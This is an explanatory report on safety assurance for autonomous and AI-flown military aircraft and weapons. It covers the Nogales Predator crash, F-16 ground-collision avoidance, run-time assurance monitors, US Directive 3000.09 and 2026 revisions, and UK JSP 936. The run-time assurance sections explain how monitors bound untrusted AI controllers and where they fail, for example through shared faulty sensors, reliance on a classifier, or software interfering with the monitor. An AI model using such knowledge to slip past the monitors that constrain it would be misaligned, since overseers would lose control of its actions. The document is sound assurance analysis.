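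The investigators named the missed checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of a flight instructor, whose presence was a condition of the pilot's approval. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which had no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. But the organisation had plenty of warning. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice that day before take-off. Technicians had responded to the latest failure by swapping the main processor boards between the consoles, which could have moved the fault to the backup. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft during the same kind of transfer, but was able to restart it.

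### Which rule would have caught it?

NATO's code, published after the crash, includes rules for handover between two workstations in one ground station. The crew must be able to see which workstation is in control, and the handover must not create an unsafe condition. The rules also require "positive control", meaning that the old workstation may not disconnect until the new one has acknowledged the connection. The Nogales transfer might have met this last requirement, since the second console was working and did take control.

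The provision that best fits the accident is in the accompanying guidance, which tells designers to pay attention to settings so that operating parameters are identical before and after a handover. An assessor who applied it would have asked what would happen if the levers were in different positions. However, a manufacturer could have replied that the checklist already told pilots to match them.

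An interlock that blocked the transfer would have been much stronger. Designers proposed one after the crash, but the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. A frozen console may report an old lever position, so such an interlock could block the transfer just when the pilot needs it. Comparing the new console's settings with the actual state of the fuel valve might be safer.

Under a similar Department of Defense precept, the outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming one confirms receiving all the data needed to operate the aircraft. If they are in different places, they should be able to talk to each other before the transfer begins. At Nogales, one pilot was both the outgoing and the incoming operator, so no second person was there to notice the lever. An automatic check is therefore more important when one person changes consoles than when two people hand over control.

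### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is on board. The US Air Force began fielding it on the F-16 fighter in 2014, mainly to prevent two kinds of accident. In one, a distracted or disoriented pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. In the other, the pilot loses consciousness because a hard turn drains blood from the brain.

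The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery almost immediately. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. If the predicted recovery would only just clear the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Some illustrative figures show how late this can be. An aircraft is diving towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, at an angle of 30 degrees, and it is upside down. If rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, the aircraft loses 150 metres while it rolls. A 5 g pull then bends its path into a curve with a radius *R* of about

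*R* = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres,

because gravity cancels roughly 1 g of the pull. The height lost in the curve is *R* × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres. With a 50-metre margin, the software has to act at about 337 metres. It could start three seconds earlier, at about 637 metres, but a pilot might be diving there deliberately during an attack.

The designers ranked their requirements: the system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots switch off equipment that interrupts them, which would leave them with no protection. The software waits until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, which avoids most disputes over control. A pilot who still disagrees can override it with a switch on the control stick. The software doesn't need the pilot's approval to act, so it still recovers the aircraft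 when the pilot is unconscious.

In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are strong evidence that it saves lives, because in several of them the pilot had no other means of survival. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system failed to act, or acted when it should not have. It also gives little information about hazards missing from the terrain map, such as a new mast or another aircraft.

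### May an uncrewed aircraft disobey its operator?

One of the Department of Defense's precepts seems to forbid an uncrewed version of this system. Under that precept, there should be "no circumstance" in which an uncrewed system overrides human control or a request to regain it. Read literally, the precept would require the system to let an operator steer it into a hillside by mistake.

However, another precept in the same guide is that the system should carry out only valid commands. A command that breaks predefined rules is invalid. The system should reject invalid commands, tell the operator and take a predefined action, such as entering a safe state. NATO's code similarly says that, except during take-off and landing, the crew should not be able to command a speed below the minimum for steady flight.

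The two precepts are compatible if people set the limits beforehand and the operator can deliberately remove them. The strike aircraft's terrain warning could then block a turn towards the hillside unless the operator also pressed an override switch. An F-16 pilot's override takes effect at once, but a remote operator's has to cross the link, so the assurer would have to account for that delay.

### Run-time assurance as an algorithm

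Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a safe one when the system is about to cross a limit. In the F-16, the complex controller is the pilot, but the same design can supervise software that nobody fully understands.

The standard for this in aviation is ASTM F3269. As the Department of Defense describes the 2017 version, a trusted framework contains a safety monitor and one or more predictable recovery functions. Together they bound a complex function that developers have not assured to the same standard. A basic version would repeat these steps many times a second:

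1. **Monitor.** Read the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from trusted sensors, and read the command that the complex controller proposes.
2. **Boundary.** Predict where that command would take the aircraft by the next cycle. Then predict a recovery from there, and check that the whole recovery stays within the limits.
3. **Switch.** If it does, pass the command to the aircraft. If it doesn't, block the command and give control to the recovery controller.
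4. **Recovery.** Fly the predicted manoeuvre, and return control only when the aircraft is well inside the limits.

Let *x* be the aircraft's predicted state at the next cycle, and let *r*(*t*, *x*) be its state *t* seconds into a recovery that starts from *x*. If *S* is the set of safe states, the monitor accepts a command only when

*r*(*t*, *x*) is in *S* for every *t* ≥ 0.

If the aircraft starts in a state from which it can recover, every command the monitor accepts leads to another such state. When the monitor rejects a command, the aircraft is still in a state that the monitor has already checked, so the recovery should work. This argument does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so developers can use a neural network as that controller in flight without first showing that all its outputs are safe.

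They must instead show that the sensors and predictions are accurate enough, that the monitor runs fast enough, and that the recovery controller works from every state in which it might take over. They must also show that the complex software cannot interfere with the monitor. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its unpredictable navigation software.

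How often the aircraft crosses a limit still depends on the quality of the complex controller. If, once every 10 hours, the controller issues a command that would take the aircraft past a limit, and the monitor or recovery fails once in 10,000 such cases, the aircraft crosses the limit once in 100,000 hours. With a worse controller that issues such a command every hour, the aircraft crosses it once in 10,000 hours. As with a human reviewer, the real rate could be much higher if one faulty altitude reading affected both the controller and the monitor.

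### Limits that nobody can write down

Run-time assurance can keep an aircraft within its limits without ensuring that it does anything useful. A poor controller might trigger a recovery every few seconds, so that the aircraft never reaches its destination. Limits can also conflict, as when a climb away from terrain leads into another aircraft's path. Designers then have to rank the limits, and the lower-ranked one is no longer guaranteed.

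The monitor also needs a limit that it can calculate from trusted measurements, such as height above the ground, distance from another aircraft or the edge of an approved area. It cannot calculate whether a target is lawful in this way, because that can depend on things no sensor measures directly, such as who is in a vehicle, what they are doing, how many civilians are nearby and what military advantage the commander expects.

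Designers can use substitutes, such as a rule that forbids weapon release within 500 metres of a listed hospital. This rule is worthwhile, but it doesn't protect a clinic too new to be on the list. Designers could also have an image classifier determine whether a vehicle is military and send the result to the monitor. The monitor would then depend on the kind of software it was meant to constrain, and its guarantee would be no more reliable than the classifier.

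The Department of Defense uses the term "deterministic checkpoint" for any point at which a person or software reviews planned behaviour and can stop it. It counts both human-in-the-loop oversight and run-time monitors as ways to bound unpredictable AI. The shared term hides an important difference in reliability. Developers can verify a software monitor because it gives the same answer to the same inputs, as the department's guide notes when it recommends deterministic software, whereas a tired operator may not respond so consistently. A person may be the only available check on whether a target is lawful, but that doesn't make the person as reliable as a monitor.

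### Aircraft flown by AI

NATO's airworthiness code excludes flight in which the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. DASA lists the same exclusion for Edition 3 and adds that, as of about 2021, the code lacked a proven safety record. A country could therefore use the code to certify much of an AI-flown aircraft's structure and control link, but would need other evidence for the AI's behaviour.

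The US Air Force has gathered some of that evidence with people on board. Its X-62A is a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. In 2023, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, AI agents flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other while closing at 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A's safety pilots could disengage the AI but did not need to during the dogfights.

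The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Fully reassessing each new version at that pace would be very hard. The Department of Defense holds that changes to learned behaviour cancel earlier validation, so the system must not act on them until someone has revalidated them. It also suggests that known, verifiable limits can speed up revalidation. A team that changes the AI between flights can reuse the evidence for an unchanged monitor, provided the new version can't push the aircraft into situations the monitor was never tested in.

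The successful dogfights are weaker evidence for an aircraft with nobody on board, because the tests had a safety pilot available throughout, even though the pilot never intervened. A safety pilot can notice problems that the monitors were not designed to detect, and can feel the aircraft's motion without waiting for a data link.

The Air Force is also developing uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October 2025. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. This could help assurance if the flight controls keep their own protected limits, because engineers would not have to reassess how the aircraft stays in the air when the tactics software changes. People are to keep the decision to use weapons, but how they approve a release is a separate question.

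In combat, the person directing a wingman may also be flying a fighter. NATO requires a ground station that controls several aircraft to have enough crew to operate each of them safely, including in an emergency. After Nogales, the NTSB doubted that one pilot was enough even for a single Predator, since an emergency could quickly overload the pilot. It recommended that a backup pilot be readily available. A fighter pilot with two wingmen has no such backup, so the safety case should not depend on that pilot to rescue either of them.

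## What must the United States show before fielding an autonomous weapon?

A run-time monitor can keep an uncrewed wingman from hitting the ground, but it can't determine who should choose the wingman's targets. The main US policy on that question is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and covers armed systems from homing missiles to uncrewed aircraft. It doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to the headquarters list of suspect vehicles.

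### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to its target.

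A small change in the operator's orders can therefore move the strike aircraft into another category.

| What the operator does | Category | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects each vehicle the software proposes | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects one particular convoy and lets the aircraft decide which lorry to hit first | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Authorises strikes on any military vehicle on the road for an hour, and watches with a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
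| Gives the same order and does not watch | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervises similar software that defends a staffed air base against a wave of incoming drones | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

The first four rows could all describe the same aircraft, classifier and weapon. The third row also answers part of the earlier question about a lorry that appears at 12:50, after the operator's general order at noon. The department does not count a general class of targets, or a type such as a particular model of tank, as a specific target group. "Any military vehicle on this road" is a class, so the aircraft, not the operator, selected the lorry.

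A veto does not change whether the directive classes a weapon as autonomous, but it can change the software's control category under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Programmes have to make both classifications because the directive also requires them to follow MIL-STD-882E for system safety.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the department intends the weapon to do, which may be less than it can do. Just Security observes that some weapons could operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. It is hard for outsiders to check whether such a weapon is operating autonomously. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use, without a data link, against convoys and retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that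 it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

For the strike aircraft, an assurer should ask for evidence that no setting, update or fault lets it fire without an accepted proposal. American commanders must also get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require senior review.

### The tanks that scatter

The department gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a specific target group. Just Security tests the term with a case in which a reconnaissance aircraft finds such a formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. The drones arrive 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original group.

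The answer should depend on whether anything kept track of the tanks. If a sensor followed each one from the moment of approval, the drones would still be attacking targets that a person selected. If the swarm instead looks for tanks of the same model, it would be selecting the targets itself, because under the department's definition a type of tank does not count as a specific target group. That would make the swarm an autonomous weapon.

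At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the formation had 10 tanks and another unit has 10 identical ones in the circle, the commander approved only half of the tanks that match the description. After a two-minute flight, the circle would cover only about 3 square kilometres.

The department already accepts a version of this problem for "fire and forget" missiles, which may switch on their seekers after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only the selected targets. There is little basis for claiming that a swarm relying on a 20-minute-old position meets that condition.

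Continuous tracking keeps the weapon on the targets the commander selected, but the risk to bystanders can still change. Suppose one of the tanks was in an open field when the commander judged that risk, and it then parks beside a school. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the commander selected the tank, but the judgement about bystanders is out of date. Classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous therefore gives little indication of whether the judgement behind an attack is current.

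The directive also partly addresses this problem by requiring weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The brigade could make its approval expire after five minutes, or exclude the streets around the school. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should state how tightly bounded a target group must be, and notes that it is also unclear who would answer for an unlawful strike after the formation broke up.

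### Showing that people can exercise judgement

The central requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. The required judgement is about the use of force, and a commander can arguably exercise it hours before an attack by choosing the weapon, the area and the duration.

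Before the department fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow human judgement over the use of force. Showing this is easier than showing that operators judge well. A screen with a clear picture, ten seconds to look at it and a reject button allows judgement even if tired operators accept every proposal. The services must certify that operators have been trained, but the directive sets no minimum rate at which they should catch wrong proposals. It requires the Pentagon's research office to oversee minimum thresholds for the autonomy's risk and reliability, but has no explicit equivalent for operators' performance.

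The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will take. It must also provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. An armed aircraft with the dual-purpose levers involved in the Nogales crash would probably fail these requirements. The relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the weapon's technologies and data sources.

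### What the tests must establish

Programmes must verify and validate hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The evidence must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, keeps engagements within their limits, and is robust enough to make failures rare and limit their effects. For weapons with AI, tests must also show that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

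The department's definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between person and machine, jamming and decoys, as well as software faults. If an operator misreads the screen and approves a strike on a bus, designers can't exclude the case from their analysis as user error.

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean making them as rare as possible, because a weapon that never fired would have none. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, whereas the civil aviation guidance does.

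Testing continues after the first operational trials. Programmes must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and look for new operating states. They must also consider the state transition matrix, a table of which states can lead to which others. For example, an update could let the strike aircraft go directly from "searching" to "attacking", skipping "awaiting approval", even if each state still worked as before. A change to the matrix may require a new test of the whole system.

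### When the link drops

Under the 2023 directive, the requirements for lost communications follow from the definitions and the general rules on failure, which includes degraded communications. The directive has no separate rule for this case.

A semi-autonomous strike aircraft that loses its link may continue towards the target its operator selected, but it may not select another. An autonomous one may, in principle, go on selecting targets as long as it stays within its limits of time, area and purpose. If it can't keep to those limits, it must end the engagement, because without a link it can't receive further input from the operator.

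By definition, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon can intervene in time. A broken link removes that ability, so a weapon that keeps firing after losing its link no longer seems to fit the category. Because some supervised weapons are exempt from senior review, an assurer should ask what the weapon does when the link fails, and reconsider the exemption if it keeps firing.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

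An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The first review examines the design and the plans. Officials check, for instance, that the way the weapon selects and engages targets accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For the second review, the programme needs results, including test evidence, training that operators and commanders use, a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's environment and inputs, and a completed legal review. The programme must repeat both reviews if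 the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A strike aircraft approved for desert roads could need new approvals before it patrolled a city.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles or ships, and deployed uncrewed vehicles, if they engage only materiel. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers only defence against attacks that are urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defences. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt. All of these weapons must still meet the requirements for design, testing and legal review.

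The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review. A service that is unsure can consult a working group of officials from across the department, but the directive does not require it to. A service that wants to avoid two rounds of senior review therefore has some reason to define a target group broadly.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The separate requirements for testing and human judgement still apply. But the waiver has no expiry date, and the directive does not require a review once the emergency is over, so a weapon could stay in service without those officials ever verifying the evidence for it.

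### Why there is no human in the loop

None of these provisions requires a human in the loop. The department defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further human input, and such weapons can enter service by passing the senior review. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, said at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A later Breaking Defense article described the rewrite as a clarification that added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

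There are good reasons not to require an operator to approve every engagement. If 12 missiles reach a ship within a minute, the operator has 5 seconds to notice each one and approve its interception. Jamming can also cut the operator off from the weapon. And an operator could easily satisfy the requirement by pressing "accept" every time. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may exercise more judgement than that operator.

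Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons. A growing number of governments and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. More testing can't answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person. People who would accept some autonomous weapons also have reason to criticise the directive, because the department that wants the weapon decides what level of human judgement is appropriate and can waive its own review.

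The case for flexibility is much stronger for missile defence than for an aircraft that hunts crewed vehicles. The directive exempts missile defence from review and requires review of the aircraft, but it allows officials to approve both. A narrower rule could require a person to select every human target and every crewed vehicle without slowing a ship's defence against missiles. Its supporters would have to accept that it would rule out some attacks under heavy jamming.

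Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive takes a similar position. That may describe current practice, but practice can change without any change to the directive's text. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it also found no direct official denial.

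### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. No revised text had been found by early December, but the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. It is therefore uncertain whether the 2023 requirements still apply unchanged.

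Under the president's memorandum, the update must account for rapid advances in AI and ensure that the systems the military adopts respect the chain of command. The White House also wants all national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, and "as needed" leaves the timing open, even though correction would come too late once a strike aircraft had released its weapon.

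*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of "autonomous weapon system" should be changed to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was already adaptable and that possible updates did not worry him much because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law.

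The Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon is setting up may also complicate the division of duties. Officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to have some of the powers of a military service, including over acquisition, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Under the 2023 directive, the services, special operations command and defence agencies must design, test and submit weapons for review, while other combatant commanders are mainly responsible for how weapons are used. If the new command buys its own weapons, a revised directive should give it the developer's duties as well.

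### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026 and included its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted that language, along with much of a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The draft would also write the existing review process into law.

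| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Design must allow appropriate levels | Department must ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels |
| Supervision | A feature of operator-supervised weapons only | Systems must allow human supervision |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for deactivating functions | Methods for intervention or termination |
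| Manual control | No general requirement | Fail-safe mechanisms that enable it |
| Monitoring | Transparent feedback on status | Adequate monitoring data for controllers |
| Records | Auditable technologies and data sources | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Incidents | Monitoring and retesting after changes | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The change in the first row is important. If the department has to ensure that people exercise judgement, a programme would need evidence of what operators do, because a screen that merely permits judgement is no longer enough. However, the committee did not define "appropriate" either, so a reviewer still couldn't tell how much judgement the text requires.

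The draft would require supervision and a means of termination, which describe a human on the loop rather than in the loop. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The fail-safe for manual control would be hard to apply to a weapon designed to work under jamming, since nobody can fly it by hand without a link. Congress would have to decide whether such a weapon complies if it ends its attack automatically, or whether the law excludes it.

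The records could be the most useful provision for assurance. If the strike aircraft stored every image, label and operator response, investigators could later identify the wrong proposals and calculate the operator's miss rate, the share of the machine's real errors that the operator accepted. The repository would need to include wrong proposals that operators rejected, as near misses, because investigators couldn't tell from mistaken strikes alone how often operators prevented one.

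The committee's text also bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in her own bill.

These provisions were still proposals in the summer of 2026, when the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. Its status in early December is unclear, but it had probably not become law. The same draft would also require a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent quotes a Pentagon memo of 30 November that still included plans in case Congress did not pass legislation for the command.

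### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other matters. They disagreed about whether a supplier's terms or the department's policy should set the limits. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connects the dispute to the June memorandum, which encourages work with AI companies if they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

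The memorandum requires agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade AI that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency can make an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House.

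The argument for the government's position is that commanders answer to elected leaders through the chain of command, whereas a company's executives do not. A supplier that could switch off software during a war would also create a hazard. If a ship's missile defence system depended on that software, the system's safety case would have to include the chance that the supplier disabled the software.

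The argument for supplier limits starts from gaps in the directive, which contains no absolute ban on autonomous weapons, gives its main requirement no fixed definition, and lets the deputy secretary waive the review. A contract term may therefore be the only firm limit on how the military uses a particular model. The supplier may also know more than the customer about where the model fails. A company that refuses one use does not decide national policy, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

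How a limit should be handled depends on the reason for it. If a supplier has no evidence that its model can tell a troop carrier from a bus in haze, that limit belongs in the safety case, whoever has the legal authority to decide. If the model would work but the supplier objects to the use, the question is political, and Congress has a better claim to settle it than either party to the contract. The memorandum's threat to end contracts could blur this distinction, because a supplier that fears being labelled obstructive may not disclose technical limits. A contract could guard against this by requiring the supplier to disclose every known limit while denying it any means of disabling the software remotely.

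## What do the United Kingdom and its allies require?

The main US rule on human judgement is in a directive about weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence has one policy for nearly all its AI, from target recognition to personnel software, and leaves much of the detail to older documents on safety and human factors. Someone assuring the strike aircraft in Britain has to read the policy and these documents together to find out what evidence they need about its operator.

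### The chain of British documents

Joint Service Publications (JSPs) set policy for the ministry's organisations, while defence standards contain requirements that the ministry can write into contracts. Two of the documents concern human factors integration, which means fitting equipment, tasks and training to the users.

| Document | Subject | What it adds to a case about an operator |
|---|---|---|
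| JSP 815 | How defence organisations manage safety | Safety decisions need evidence |
| JSP 376 | Safety when buying equipment | Buyers have to deal with safety before the equipment enters service |
| Def Stan 00-056 | Safety of a whole system | The contractor's safety case can include people and procedures |
| Def Stan 00-055 | Safety of software and other programmable parts | Evidence about the software the operator supervises |
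| JSP 912 and Def Stan 00-251 | Human factors integration | Evidence that the design suits its users |
| JSP 936 | Dependable AI | Extra requirements wherever a system contains AI |

The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires project teams to include the safety risks of AI in the wider safety case and, where appropriate, to comply with both safety standards. It covers planning tools as well as weapons, but not search engines, predictive text or low-risk office software.

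Some of the older documents don't fully cover AI. Def Stan 00-055 addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI, so a mission planner that works from hand-written expert rules may need extra requirements. For human oversight, the gap in the human factors documents matters more. JSP 936 makes the JSP 912 process compulsory for military equipment, yet the ministry acknowledges in a footnote that neither JSP 912 nor Def Stan 00-251 specifically addresses AI. An ordinary human factors assessment should still reveal that an operator can't read the screen in sunlight, but it is less likely to show the team how to test whether the operator will question a classifier that is usually right.

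The public version of JSP 936 dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, but by early December 2026 neither a newer version nor a public copy of Part 2, the guidance on how to comply, had turned up. The Defence AI Centre has, however, published a handbook for practitioners, which Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes as following an AI system through the stages of its life. *Supporting Resources* offers a tool to start discussions about ethics in project teams, but warns that the tool does not replace the formal risk assessment.

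The ministry calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it, provided the team assesses and manages the additional risk.

### What counts as human control

British policy rests on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936 defines neither phrase. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a review of how its organisations apply the policy, links context-appropriate involvement to the legal obligations people have when they develop, assure or use a system. An engineer who restricts the strike aircraft to one road is therefore involved, even if no operator approves the strike.

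JSP 936 requires a written account, for every agreed context of use, of where people are involved and who is accountable. Like Directive 3000.09, it does not require a human in the loop. If the context changes, the team must re-examine the means of control. Suppose the account for one aircraft says that the operator studies each image for ten seconds. If the operator later supervises three aircraft that together send nine proposals a minute, the operator has less than seven seconds for each, so the account is no longer true.

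The Ministry of Defence also requires measures that constrain the AI's behaviour, such as limits on place, time or function. These are easier to verify than "meaningful" control because testers can try to make an aircraft release a weapon outside the approved area or after the approved period.

The ministry has no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks this unlikely if teams follow the policy. Having no list makes sense in so far as the same aircraft could be lawful over an empty road and unlawful over a town. However, it also means that no weapon is presumed unacceptable from the start. To reject an aircraft, officials have to conclude that it is uncontrollable, possibly after years of work and spending on it.

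### A function allocation for every mode

Paragraph 125 is probably the most useful provision in JSP 936 for an assurer. It requires teams to analyse how people and AI divide functions in all modes and at all levels of autonomy. The analysis must show how people help keep the system safe and resilient, provide evidence for safety cases and legal reviews, and ensure there is no "accountability gap".

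For the strike aircraft, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Mode | What the software does | What people do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patrol | Labels vehicles and proposes strikes | The operator accepts or rejects each proposal | The image is too poor to judge |
| One operator, three aircraft | Does the same on each aircraft | The operator moves between screens | The operator accepts a proposal to clear the queue |
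| Lost link | Flies a stored route and holds fire | Planners have already chosen the route | Nobody has recorded who approved it |
| First patrol after retraining | Labels vehicles with a new model | The operator relies on experience of the old one | The new model makes unfamiliar mistakes |

If the team tested only the first mode, it would measure the operator under the easiest conditions.

According to the ministry, having no accountability gap means that people remain both accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. A signed list of names can show who is accountable, but the team needs trials to show that those people have control. An operator whose veto always arrives after the weapon has left the aircraft has no control, even if the list is complete.

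The UK *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* states that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". That rules out blaming the software for a mistaken strike. It could leave the operator with the blame instead, but JSP 936 states that responsibility does not belong solely to the operator. Managers have to name the people responsible for other contributions, such as the correctness of the training data.

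Using one analysis for both the safety case and the legal review helps engineers and lawyers work from the same assumptions about human oversight. With separate analyses, engineers might assume that the operator has ten seconds to decide, while lawyers assume that an intelligence analyst also checks the image. But an error in a shared analysis affects both the safety case and the legal review. If the analysis overstates how often operators reject wrong proposals, engineers and lawyers will both rely on the false figure, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

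### What teams must do and what they should do

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that teams ought to apply as far as possible. This distinction matters for several provisions on human oversight.

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Analyse the allocation of functions in every mode | Must |
| Set human factors requirements with acceptance criteria | Must |
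| Involve users in testing, including after retraining the AI | Must |
| Monitor the AI's performance in use | Must |
| Have a relevant expert check output that supports important or risky decisions | Should |
| Consider what users need to learn about the system's limits | Should |
| Appoint an ethics manager and arrange independent ethics assurance for projects with significant ethical risk | Should |

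The acceptance criteria are the closest JSP 936 comes to a minimum standard for operators. A team could require operators to reject at least 95 of every 100 wrong proposals in haze, and redesign the screen if they fell short. But the ministry sets no figure and does not require the criteria to cover wrong proposals, so a team could instead measure whether operators find the screen easy to use.

The rules are firmer about the AI itself. Teams must set performance targets for it and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that reflects the risk of failure. If AI replaces or supplements human decisions, teams must also consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. The Ministry of Defence suggests it may be enough to show that the new arrangement is at least as good as the old one.

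Such a comparison can mislead. Suppose analysts working without AI wrongly label 1 in 200 civilian vehicles as military. The strike aircraft's classifier mislabels 1 in 100, but in clear weather its operator accepts only a quarter of those mistakes, so the final error rate is 1 in 400, half that of the analysts. In haze, the operator accepts three quarters of the mistakes, and the error rate rises to about 1 in 133, which is worse than the analysts' rate.

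The number of vehicles matters too. If the analysts could examine 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, they would make 5 mistakes. An automated patrol that examines 10,000 would make 25, even in clear weather. An assurer should therefore compare the expected harm over a whole operation as well as the error rate for each decision.

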